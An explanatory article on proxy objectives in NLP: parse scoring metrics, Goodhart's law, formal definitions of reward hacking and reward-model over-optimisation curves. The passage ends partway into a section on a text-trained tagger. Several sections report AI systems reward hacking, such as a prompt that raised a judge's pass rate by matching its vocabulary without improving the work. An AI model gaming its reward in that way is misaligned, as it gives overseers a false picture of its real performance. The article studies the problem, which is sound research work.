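# Proxy objectives that diverge from linguistic validity in NLP training, and how to detect the divergence

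## Linguistic structure, training signals and how each is scored

In natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for handling human language, a *proxy objective* is a measurable signal that a system is trained to improve in place of the *intended target*, which is what its developers want it to get right. For instance, developers who want good translations may train a system to raise an automatic score that counts the word sequences its output shares with a human translation. Developers use proxies because training adjusts a system many thousands of times, each adjustment needs a number to guide it, and nobody can ask a reader or a linguist that often.

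Improving a proxy objective does not always improve the target it stands in for, a risk often called Goodhart's law. Many NLP systems analyse sentence structure as a step towards another result, and many generate text. *Linguistic validity* is the agreement of such an analysis or text with the grammar of the language. As a proxy score rises, linguistic validity may rise, stay the same or fall. Finding out which requires a way to represent grammatical structure and a way to score it.

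### One sentence, two structures

"I saw the man with the telescope" can mean that the speaker looked through a telescope or that the man was carrying one. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, call the structures behind these two readings equally valid.

The *part-of-speech tags*, labels for the grammatical class of each word, are the same in both. In the tagset of the Penn Treebank, the standard collection of analysed English sentences, they are I/PRP saw/VBD the/DT man/NN with/IN the/DT telescope/NN. PRP marks a personal pronoun, VBD a past-tense verb, DT a determiner, NN a singular noun and IN a preposition. A tagger has to recognise that *saw* is a verb here and not a noun, but even perfect tags don't show who had the telescope.

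The readings differ in their *constituents*, the groups of words that behave as single units. As evidence that such units exist, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, point out that a whole noun phrase can stand before a verb where most of its separate words cannot: "three parties from Brooklyn arrive" is English and "from arrive" is not. A *constituency tree* nests these units inside one another. Written with brackets, where S is a sentence and NP, VP and PP are noun, verb and prepositional phrases, the two trees are:

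```
Speaker uses the telescope:
[S [NP I] [VP saw [NP the man] [PP with [NP the telescope]]]]

Man has the telescope:
[S [NP I] [VP saw [NP [NP the man] [PP with [NP the telescope]]]]]
```

A *dependency tree* links each word except one, the *root*, to another word, its *head*, and labels the link. It doesn't group words into phrases. *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the labels of Universal Dependencies, an open project with almost 200 collections of such trees in more than 100 languages. If *I saw the man with the telescope* means that the speaker used the telescope, *saw* is the root, *I* depends on it as subject and *man* as object, each *the* depends on its noun, *with* depends on *telescope*, and *telescope* depends on *saw*. If the man had the telescope, one link changes, and *telescope* depends on *man*.

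### Scoring a tree against a reference

A *treebank* is a corpus whose sentences carry syntactic trees that people have made or checked. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes how the Penn Treebank was built. A parser, a program that assigns trees to sentences, produced tree fragments, which annotators joined and corrected at an average of about 750 words an hour. By late 1992, about 2.9 million words had trees. Researchers train parsers on one part of a treebank and test them on another by comparing the parsers' trees with the annotators'.

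The measure for dependency trees is the *attachment score*. The unlabelled score (UAS) is the share of words that receive the correct head; the labelled score (LAS) also requires the correct label on the link. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Book me the flight through Houston", a parser finds the right head for five of the six words but mislabels one of those links, so its UAS is 5/6 and its LAS is 4/6. On the telescope sentence, a parser that picks the wrong reading still gets six of the seven heads right, for a UAS of 86%, even though that reading is wrong about who held the telescope.

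For constituency trees the measure is *bracketing F1*. List the word spans that each tree treats as units. Precision $P$ is the share of the predicted tree's spans that the reference tree also has, recall $R$ is the share of the reference tree's spans that the prediction found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared spans}}{\text{predicted spans} + \text{reference spans}}$$

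The right-hand form, which appears in the lecture notes *Statistical Parsing* (2017), is easier to use by hand. In this example, the reference is the tree in which the speaker uses the telescope. It has five units of two or more words: the whole sentence, *saw the man with the telescope*, *the man*, *with the telescope* and *the telescope*. The count excludes single words because they are units in every tree. A tree identical to the reference shares all five units and scores 2 × 5 / (5 + 5) = 1.

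Now compare a strictly left-branching tree, which glues each new word onto everything before it: [[[[[[I saw] the] man] with] the] telescope]. Its six units start with *I saw*, *I saw the* and *I saw the man*, and only the last, the whole sentence, is in the reference. So $P$ = 1/6, $R$ = 1/5 and F1 = 2 × 1 / (6 + 5) = 0.18. The same arithmetic for some other trees gives:

| Predicted tree | Units | Shared with reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
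|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 5 | 5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.00 |
| Correct reading, always two branches | 6 | 5 | 5/6 | 5/5 | 0.91 |
| Wrong reading (man has the telescope) | 6 | 5 | 5/6 | 5/5 | 0.91 |
| Strictly right-branching | 6 | 4 | 4/6 | 4/5 | 0.73 |
| Strictly left-branching | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 0.18 |

The right-branching tree, [I [saw [the [man [with [the telescope]]]]]], is as mechanical as the left-branching one, but it scores well because English phrases tend to branch to the right. An F1 of 0.73 therefore means little without the score of a *trivial baseline*, a tree made without linguistic knowledge, on the same sentences.

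The two rows at 0.91 are more of a problem, because only one of the trees has the right meaning. The reference verb phrase has three parts side by side (*saw*, *the man*, *with the telescope*), as Penn Treebank verb phrases often do. A tree that allows only two branches at each node has to group *saw the man* first, and this extra unit lowers its score by exactly as much as the misreading's own extra unit does. Converting the reference to two-way branching before scoring gives the correct tree 1.00 and the misreading 0.83.

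Other conventions also change F1, so two scores are comparable only if they follow the same conventions. If the count leaves out the whole-sentence span, which every tree gets right, the left-branching tree's score drops to zero. PARSEVAL, the standard procedure for scoring constituency parsers, also requires the label of each phrase to match. A *latent tree*, which a model builds internally without being trained on correct trees, usually has no labels, so researchers compare only the spans.

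### What "valid" can mean

All of these scores measure validity as agreement with an annotation scheme, the set of rules the annotators followed. This is the easiest kind of validity to measure because the treebank already exists.

Speakers' judgement is another standard, and the natural one for text that a system has written. Anyone who knows English rejects "I saw man the with telescope the" without needing a tree. These judgements come in degrees, whereas a formal grammar either generates a sentence or does not. Jurafsky and Martin call that hard line a very simplified model of natural language. Speakers' judgements are also the basis for *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. A *probe*, which is a small model trained to read structure out of another model's internal states, usually needs annotated trees instead.

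Linguists also use constituency tests, which apply speakers' judgement to parts of a sentence such as "I saw the man with the telescope." In the substitution test, a pronoun replaces the supposed unit, so "I saw him with the telescope" shows that *the man* is a constituent. In the stand-alone answer test, the unit must work as a reply. "With the telescope" can answer "How did you see the man?", and "The man with the telescope" can answer "Who did you see?" Each reply fits one reading of the sentence and is a constituent in the tree for that reading. *Saw the* and *man with* fail both tests. The tests sometimes conflict. Joining with *and* is supposed to work only for constituents, yet "I saw, and you photographed, the man" is acceptable, and most theories of syntax deny that *I saw* is a unit. Careful analysts therefore apply several tests before deciding.

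Judged by these other senses, a treebank is good but imperfect. Some of its faults are human errors. In an early experiment on part-of-speech tags, Marcus's annotators, all with graduate training in linguistics, disagreed on 4.1% of words when correcting a program's output and on 7.2% when tagging by hand. Annotators later proofread over a million words of trees at about 4,000 words an hour, which was too fast to check every prepositional phrase, the kind of phrase that causes the telescope problem.

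Other faults come from the annotation scheme. The Penn Treebank doesn't mark the internal structure of simple noun phrases. Vadas and Curran criticize this in *Parsing Noun Phrases in the Penn Treebank* because phrases with different structures get identical annotation. In *world oil prices*, the word *oil* belongs with *prices*, while in *crude oil prices* it belongs with *crude*, but a parser that recovered this difference would get no credit for it. The most widely used English dependency treebanks were converted automatically from phrase-structure trees, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the conversion never produces crossing links, even for sentences that need them.

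Schemes also disagree with each other. Universal Dependencies prefers content words as heads, so *with* depends on *telescope* and *telescope* on *saw*. Some older schemes make the preposition the head, so *telescope* depends on *with* and *with* on *saw*. A parser trained on one scheme and scored on the other gets two words of the telescope sentence wrong, for a UAS of 5/7, even if its analysis is correct under the scheme it learned. A parser that is scored on its own scheme but attaches the phrase to the wrong word gets only one word wrong. Neither scheme is simply the truth about English. According to the Universal Dependencies guidelines in *Syntax*, some of the project's links are just convenient encodings of relations that do not involve a head.

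Some sentences have more than one correct tree. *Bracketing Guidelines for Treebank II Style* (Bies, Ferguson and colleagues, 1995) uses the telescope sentence to introduce a mark for "permanent predictable ambiguity". Annotators use the mark only when the context doesn't settle where a phrase attaches. They attach the phrase at the likelier place and mark the other plausible places. Looking for such cases takes time, and the mark occurs only about 40 times in the treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text. Everywhere else the annotators chose one tree. Often the context justified the choice, but sometimes the alternatives were equally good. For example, one news story in the corpus mentions a boatload of samurai warriors "blown ashore 375 years ago", and it makes no difference whether the boatload or the warriors were blown ashore. A parser still loses points if it chooses a correct tree that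 differs from the annotator's.

### Proxy objective, downstream score and intended target

A parser's output often feeds a *downstream task*, an application that uses the analysis, such as translation or text classification. Wu (2022) formalizes this arrangement in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*. Given a sentence $x$, the parser picks its highest-scoring structure $\hat z$, and a second component turns $\hat z$ into an answer $\hat y$, such as a translation. An *intermediate loss* compares $\hat z$ with the correct structure $z^*$, and a *downstream loss* compares $\hat y$ with the correct answer $y$. Training on only the downstream loss never uses $z^*$, so it does not penalize an incorrect structure that leads to a good answer.

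Suppose a company's intended target is translations that convey the original's meaning. It trains its parser to agree with a treebank, so treebank agreement is the proxy objective. It then measures the translations of test sentences with an automatic metric, which gives the downstream score. If the company retrains the parser to raise that metric directly, the metric becomes the proxy objective as well as the downstream score. It is still not the target, because a fluent translation can match most of a reference translation but say that the wrong person has a telescope. A report that "performance improved" may refer to any of these quantities.

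How much linguistic validity matters depends on what the developers want. For a parser that annotates texts for linguists, valid trees are the goal, so a drop in their quality is a failure whatever else improves. The translation company cares about valid trees only as a means to good translations. The target language may have to express "using a telescope" and "having a telescope" differently, so a wrong tree can produce a wrong translation. Wu adds that the treebank's way of drawing trees may not be the best one for the task, so departing from it could help. For a program that sorts news stories into sport and politics, validity is nearly irrelevant, because both telescope trees and the left-branching one can lead to the same label. Poor bracketing F1 is not a fault in the sorter unless somebody presents its trees as an explanation of English grammar.

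### Training on likelihood and training on reward

Likelihood training teaches a model to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, introduce the idea with a sentence about the water of Walden Pond being "so beautifully ...", which a reader might finish with *blue* or *clear* but hardly with *refrigerator*. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these over its words:

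$$p(w_1 \dots w_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the texts in the training corpus more probable. Researchers then compute the model's *perplexity* on text held back from training. *Natural Language Processing* (Singh, 2024) defines perplexity as the $N$th root of the text's inverse probability, $p(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N}$. Lower is better. A model that gives every word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Grammar helps a model predict words, since a noun is more likely than a verb after *the*, but so do topic, set phrases and repetition, and perplexity does not separate their effects. It is calculated from word probabilities alone, without parse trees, so it does not directly measure whether a model has correctly identified who had the telescope in a sentence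 like *I saw the man with the telescope*.

Reinforcement learning starts from what the system does. The system produces an output, which may be a tree, a translation or a worked solution, and something returns a number, the *reward*: a translation score, a person's rating, or 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. REINFORCE, a standard method, changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

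$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward for output $y$ on input $x$, and $b$ is a baseline such as a running average of recent rewards. An output that beats the baseline becomes likelier, and one that falls short becomes less likely. The method suits parsers because choosing a tree is all or nothing. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the chosen tree exactly as it was, so ordinary training, which follows the slope of the error, has no slope to follow through that step. REINFORCE needs only the reward and the probability of the choices made. Williams and colleagues describe a parser that can learn either way, from treebank-style trees or, through REINFORCE, from the accuracy of a sentence classifier that uses its trees. In the second setting every step in building a tree shares the reward for the final classification. If the classifier answers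 correctly, grouping *saw the* earns as much as grouping *the man*.

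## Theory: why improving a proxy can damage the target

Training that rewards *saw the* as much as *the man* pushes a parser neither towards English phrases nor away from them. Training can do damage only if some change that raises the proxy makes the structure worse. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general danger in 1975. In the wording that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the regularity collapses, which can happen in more than one way.

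### Four mechanisms

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms by which improving a proxy can damage the target. *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize them.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing by the proxy partly means choosing by luck. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. A translation company does something similar if it generates several translations of each sentence and keeps the one with the best automatic score. Some of the translations it keeps are good, but others just happen to share their wording with the reference.

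*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with its target in the ordinary range but not outside it. Among sentences that people write, a language model usually assigns a garbled one a lower probability than a well-formed one. But searching all possible strings for the most probable one can lead outside that range, to a single phrase repeated over and over, which is very predictable but isn't English prose. *Embedded Agency* rates this mechanism as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

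In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. Short sentences are easier to parse and translate than long ones, so the sentences in a test set with the best translations tend to have the best parse trees. If the company improves its translations by adding a bigger dictionary, the parse trees do not change.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone games the proxy. For example, a contestant in a translation competition who knows that the metric counts word sequences shared with the reference translations can pad the output with stock phrases common in references. Ordinary training keeps whatever raises the score, so it can produce the same padding without anyone intending it.

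### How much quality survives selection on a noisy score

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let $X$ be the true quality of an output and let the score be $\hat X = X + Z$, where $Z$ is noise independent of quality. If both are normally distributed, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the quality to expect behind a score of $\hat x$:

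$$\text{expected quality} = \mu_X + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}\,\bigl(\hat x - \mu_X - \mu_Z\bigr)$$

Here $\mu_X$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the mean and variance of quality, and $\mu_Z$ and $\sigma_Z^2$ are those of the noise. Suppose that translation quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the metric adds noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. A translation that scores 80 is 30 points above the mean, and its expected quality is 50 + 30/2 = 65. On average, noise accounts for the other 15 points.

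The company can select harder by drawing more candidates. *Best-of-n* sampling draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With the numbers above it gives:

| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 |

The score increasingly overstates quality, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only mechanism, true reward would always rise with the proxy. In their experiments, true reward eventually fell, so something else must have contributed.

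One possible cause is the distribution of the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same model of a goal plus an error. They find only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. But suppose the errors follow a power law, where huge values are rare but far more common than under a normal curve. If the tail of the errors is also thicker than the tail of quality itself, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring outputs. A moderately high score often comes from a good translation, but an extremely high one almost has to come from a scoring error, because no translation is that good.

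Normal distributions can also produce a decline if right and wrong outputs differ in how widely their scores spread. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats problems whose answers are either correct or wrong. Scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and scores of wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Best-of-n helps at first if $\mu_c > \mu_w$. It eventually hurts if $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, because the most extreme scores then belong to wrong answers. The turnover comes at roughly

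$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose a scorer rates correct trees one point above wrong ones on average. If the standard deviation for wrong trees is larger by 0.5, wrong trees catch up at about $e^2 \approx 7$ candidates. If it is larger by 0.25, they catch up at about $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$. The formula is approximate, but it shows how a developer who tests with 100 candidates could detect the first fault and miss the second.

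### When a proxy counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule, possibly involving chance, for choosing outputs, and $J(\pi)$ is the average reward it earns. A proxy $R_1$ and a true reward $R_2$ form a *hackable* pair if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

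$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, some switch of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Nearly every proxy is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if every policy is allowed, a pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. For example, three translations A, B and C might have true qualities of 1, 0.8 and 0 and metric scores of 1, 0.2 and 0. The metric ranks the translations correctly. But a system that always produces B has quality 0.8 and a metric score of 0.2, while one that picks A or C with equal probability averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first system to the second therefore raises the metric and lowers quality.

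Safe proxies exist when the system can choose only among a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. Rewarding the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though cleaning the kitchen earns no reward. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

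They also define a *simplification*, a proxy that treats some outcomes as equal when the true reward ranks them differently, but never reverses their order. For example, among parsers with fixed outputs, replacing exact F1 with a pass mark gives many trees the same score but never puts a worse tree above a better one. At the extreme, a constant reward scores everything equally and is never hackable. So a parser trained on a signal unrelated to its trees can produce terrible trees without any reward hacking.

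If a pair is hackable, a bad switch exists, but training might never make it. Other definitions therefore consider the policies that maximise the proxy. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which deals with rewards combined from several scores, says hacking occurs if every such policy earns less true reward than some policy with a lower proxy score. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward, and call the proxy hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. It suits retrained parsers well because the parser before retraining is an obvious base policy.

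### A good correlation that still selects the worst output

A proxy can correlate with quality and still lead to something worse than the starting point. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three outputs. Each has a true quality $q$ and a score $s$ for a feature that doesn't matter, and the proxy is $r = 0.6q + 0.4s$.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious score | Proxy |
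|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The three outputs could be a good translation, a clumsy one, and a rare one full of phrases that the metric happens to score highly. Before any optimisation, the average quality is 0.743 and the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88. A developer who checked the metric on a sample of outputs would have good reason to trust it.

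Now the developer trains the system to raise the proxy, with a penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities $\pi_0$. This is the usual set-up in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. The best policy under that trade-off is

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\lambda}$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation. Gans works out the two ends of the process, and the rows in between follow from the same formula:

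| Strength $1/\lambda$ | Share of output 3 | Average proxy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 29 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 300 | 94% | 0.639 | 0.429 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly removes the clumsy output 2, which raises both the proxy and quality. After that, training can raise the proxy further only by replacing output 1 with output 3, for a gain of 0.02. About three quarters of the total proxy gain comes before quality peaks, and quality falls by more than half over the remaining quarter.

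Best-of-n has the same effect here. Average quality peaks at 0.84 with four candidates and drops to 0.47 with a hundred. The initial correlation did not predict this drop because output 3 made up only 2% of the sample used to calculate it.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022 using GPT-3 models. Having people judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They used this model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

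They plotted the gold score against distance from the starting model. Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if two models give every output the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

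Here $\alpha$ sets the rate of gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values for both. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Under best-of-n, the whole gain is lost at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the distance of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope would be infinite.

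The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 candidates, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more preference data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL isn't a fair way to compare the methods.

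The "true" reward in these experiments was another model's score, and nobody measured grammar. The curves are evidence that over-optimisation happens in language models and has a regular shape, but they don't show that linguistic validity follows the same shape.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. So the problem persists without an explicit reward model.

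The 2022 study had found no clean rule for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The reasoning is that a policy that stays close to its starting point can select only weakly among responses, and a policy informed by only $M$ comparisons can distinguish only a limited number of them. Beyond the point where $K$ matches the logarithm of the useful data, further optimisation risks fitting the proxy's errors. The test of the data part used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest proxy, a plain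 $\log M$ did almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ increases by only about 40%.

A flawed proxy doesn't always produce a peak. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is always numerically wrong but harmless, because it ranks every output correctly. Wahi also reports a case in which the proxy was an automated judge's pass rate for a system's stated reasons. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

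### How many times the curve can turn

If quality can only rise and then fall, developers can find the best stopping point by looking for the first decline. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem to that effect. It concerns a family of policies $\pi_\theta$ in which a larger $\theta$ means stronger optimisation, such as best-of-n with $\theta = n$. Let $x$ be an output's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability density that the policy gives to that rank. For best-of-n it is $n x^{n-1}$. The theorem assumes that:

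- if one policy is more strongly optimised than another, its density divided by the other's rises strictly with $x$, so stronger optimisation always shifts probability towards higher ranks;
- the rate of change $\partial_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in $x$;
- the true reward $r(x)$ is bounded and never negative.

The stated conclusion is that the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one interior extremum, which is a peak or a trough. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

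The theorem is too strong as printed. Suppose that outputs ranked between 0.80 and 0.95 have a true reward of 1, that outputs above 0.999 also have 1, and that all others have 0. This example satisfies every assumption. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is $0.95^n - 0.80^n + 1 - 0.999^n$, which rises from about 0.15 for one candidate to 0.50 for nine, falls to 0.10 for sixty, and rises again to 0.63 for a thousand. The proof wrongly applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with $\theta$.

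The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank increases. In Gans's example, the qualities in order of proxy score are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, so they change direction once and average quality has one peak. With real outputs, nobody knows in advance how many changes there will be. A developer who saw quality collapse at sixty candidates in the example above would be wrong to assume that a thousand must be worse. Khalaf and colleagues also need a sample of true rewards to locate the peak, because the proxy alone doesn't show where it is. Their theorem covers families with one adjustable strength, and the steps of an ordinary training run don't necessarily form such a family.

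### Explanations that need no hacking

Bad trees at the end of training don't prove over-optimisation. For many NLP systems, three other explanations are at least as plausible, and none of them involves the proxy rewarding bad structure.

Often the proxy doesn't determine the structure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reward compresses a rich goal into one number, so that very different behaviours get the same score. Its example is a flawed evaluator that rates a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. Similarly, two grammars can give a corpus equal likelihood but assign different trees to its sentences. Which grammar training reaches then depends on the random starting values and the model's built-in tendencies. If this explains the divergence, validity should stay flat or drift while the proxy improves, and runs from different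 random starts should reach similar proxy scores with different trees. A little annotated data should also steer the system to valid trees without worsening the proxy score.

Another possibility is that the task ignores some distinctions, as news sorting ignores who had the telescope. In Gans's account, developers usually add a penalty on complexity to the training loss, so training may drop a distinction that lowers the rest of the loss by less than it adds to the penalty. In his illustration, a model should give one group of cases a low probability and another a high one, but training pulls both towards the middle until they get nearly the same score. No later decision rule that uses only the score can separate them. Gans's formal result covers yes-or-no predictions and requires conditions that some common loss weightings violate, so it applies to parsers only by analogy. If the same thing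 happens in parsers, structure that the task uses should survive or improve, the same unused distinctions should be missing in every run, and training on a task that needs them should bring them back.

Finally, objectives may compete for a model's capacity. A small network may not have enough parameters both to build treebank-style trees and to support good translations. Validity then falls as the proxy rises, which looks much like over-optimisation. Enlarging the network should help to distinguish the two, because a capacity problem ought to shrink. Over-optimisation did not shrink when Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one and kept the proxy fixed. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They describe this as a brief exploration, though, so it would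 be unwise to rely on model size alone.

In each case the proxy rises during training. The explanations differ in what should happen to linguistic validity:

| Explanation | Course of linguistic validity | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on a noisy score | Rises, but more slowly than the proxy | The gap widens without a fall |
| Over-optimisation | Rises and then falls, or falls from the start | The very highest-scoring outputs are worse than those just below them |
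| Proxy does not determine structure | Stays flat or drifts | Different random starts give different trees and similar proxy scores |
| Task ignores some distinctions | Holds up for what the task uses; fades or never develops for the rest | Every run lacks the same distinctions |
| Competition for capacity | Falls as the proxy rises | A larger model loses less |

Checking most of these predictions requires measurements taken during training. A latent-tree model that finishes with a bracketing F1 of 0.30 may have started there, in which case training did no damage, or it may have started as a treebank parser at 0.90, in which case training destroyed most of what it had learned. More than one explanation can apply to the same run. A parser tuned for translation might lose distinctions that translation doesn't need and also over-optimise the translation metric.

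### When divergence is a failure

Every definition of reward hacking requires a true reward, which the developers choose. Suppose a parser's F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.80 during retraining, while readers find the resulting translations clearer. This is reward hacking if the true reward is agreement with the treebank, but a success if it is readers' understanding. Further study of the trees can't settle which it is, because the disagreement is about what the parser is for.

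However, developers should choose the true reward before they see the results. Linguistic validity is sometimes part of the target even though the task score leaves it out. This is clearest for generated text, which people have to read. It is also true of a latent tree that researchers present as evidence about English, and of a model's written reasoning if people use it to check the answer. Wang and colleagues note that a reward for correct final answers ignores the steps that led to them.

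Reuse is a harder case. A company may be happy with a parser that serves only its translator, and then want the same parser for answering questions. Gans shows that a generator trained hard on one weighting of several goals can do worse under a different weighting than a system that keeps its options and chooses among them later. This loss matters only if the other use comes up, so a developer who is sure that it won't can reasonably accept the loss.

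The kind of agreement the parser loses also matters. If retraining only switches the parser to another scheme's treatment of prepositions, the attachment score drops, but a simple rule converts all the trees back. If the parser instead attaches every *with*-phrase to the verb, the score may drop less, because that is often the right answer. But the two readings of the telescope sentence then get the same tree, and no rule that uses only the tree can tell them apart. This makes the second error worse for anyone who needs to know who had the telescope, even if it lowers the score less.

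## Taggers and grammars trained to predict text

A developer with annotated text can train a system on the words alone to make them more probable, and compare its output with the annotations after every training round. Merialdo (1994), in *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, did this for part-of-speech tags. In most runs, the text became more probable while the tags became less accurate.

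### Re-estimating a tagger

Merialdo's tagger was a *hidden Markov model*. It treats a text as the result of two repeated choices: a tag, which depends on the two tags before it, and then a word, which depends only on its tag. For words $W = w_1 \dots w_n$ and tags $T = t_1 \dots t_n$,

$$p(W,T) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h(t_i \mid t_{i-2}, t_{i-1})\; k(w_i \mid t_i)$$

In "I saw the man", $h$ gives the probability of a noun after a verb and a determiner, and $k$ gives the probability that a noun is the word *man*. A dictionary lists the tags each word can have, and the tagger picks the most probable sequence of permitted tags.

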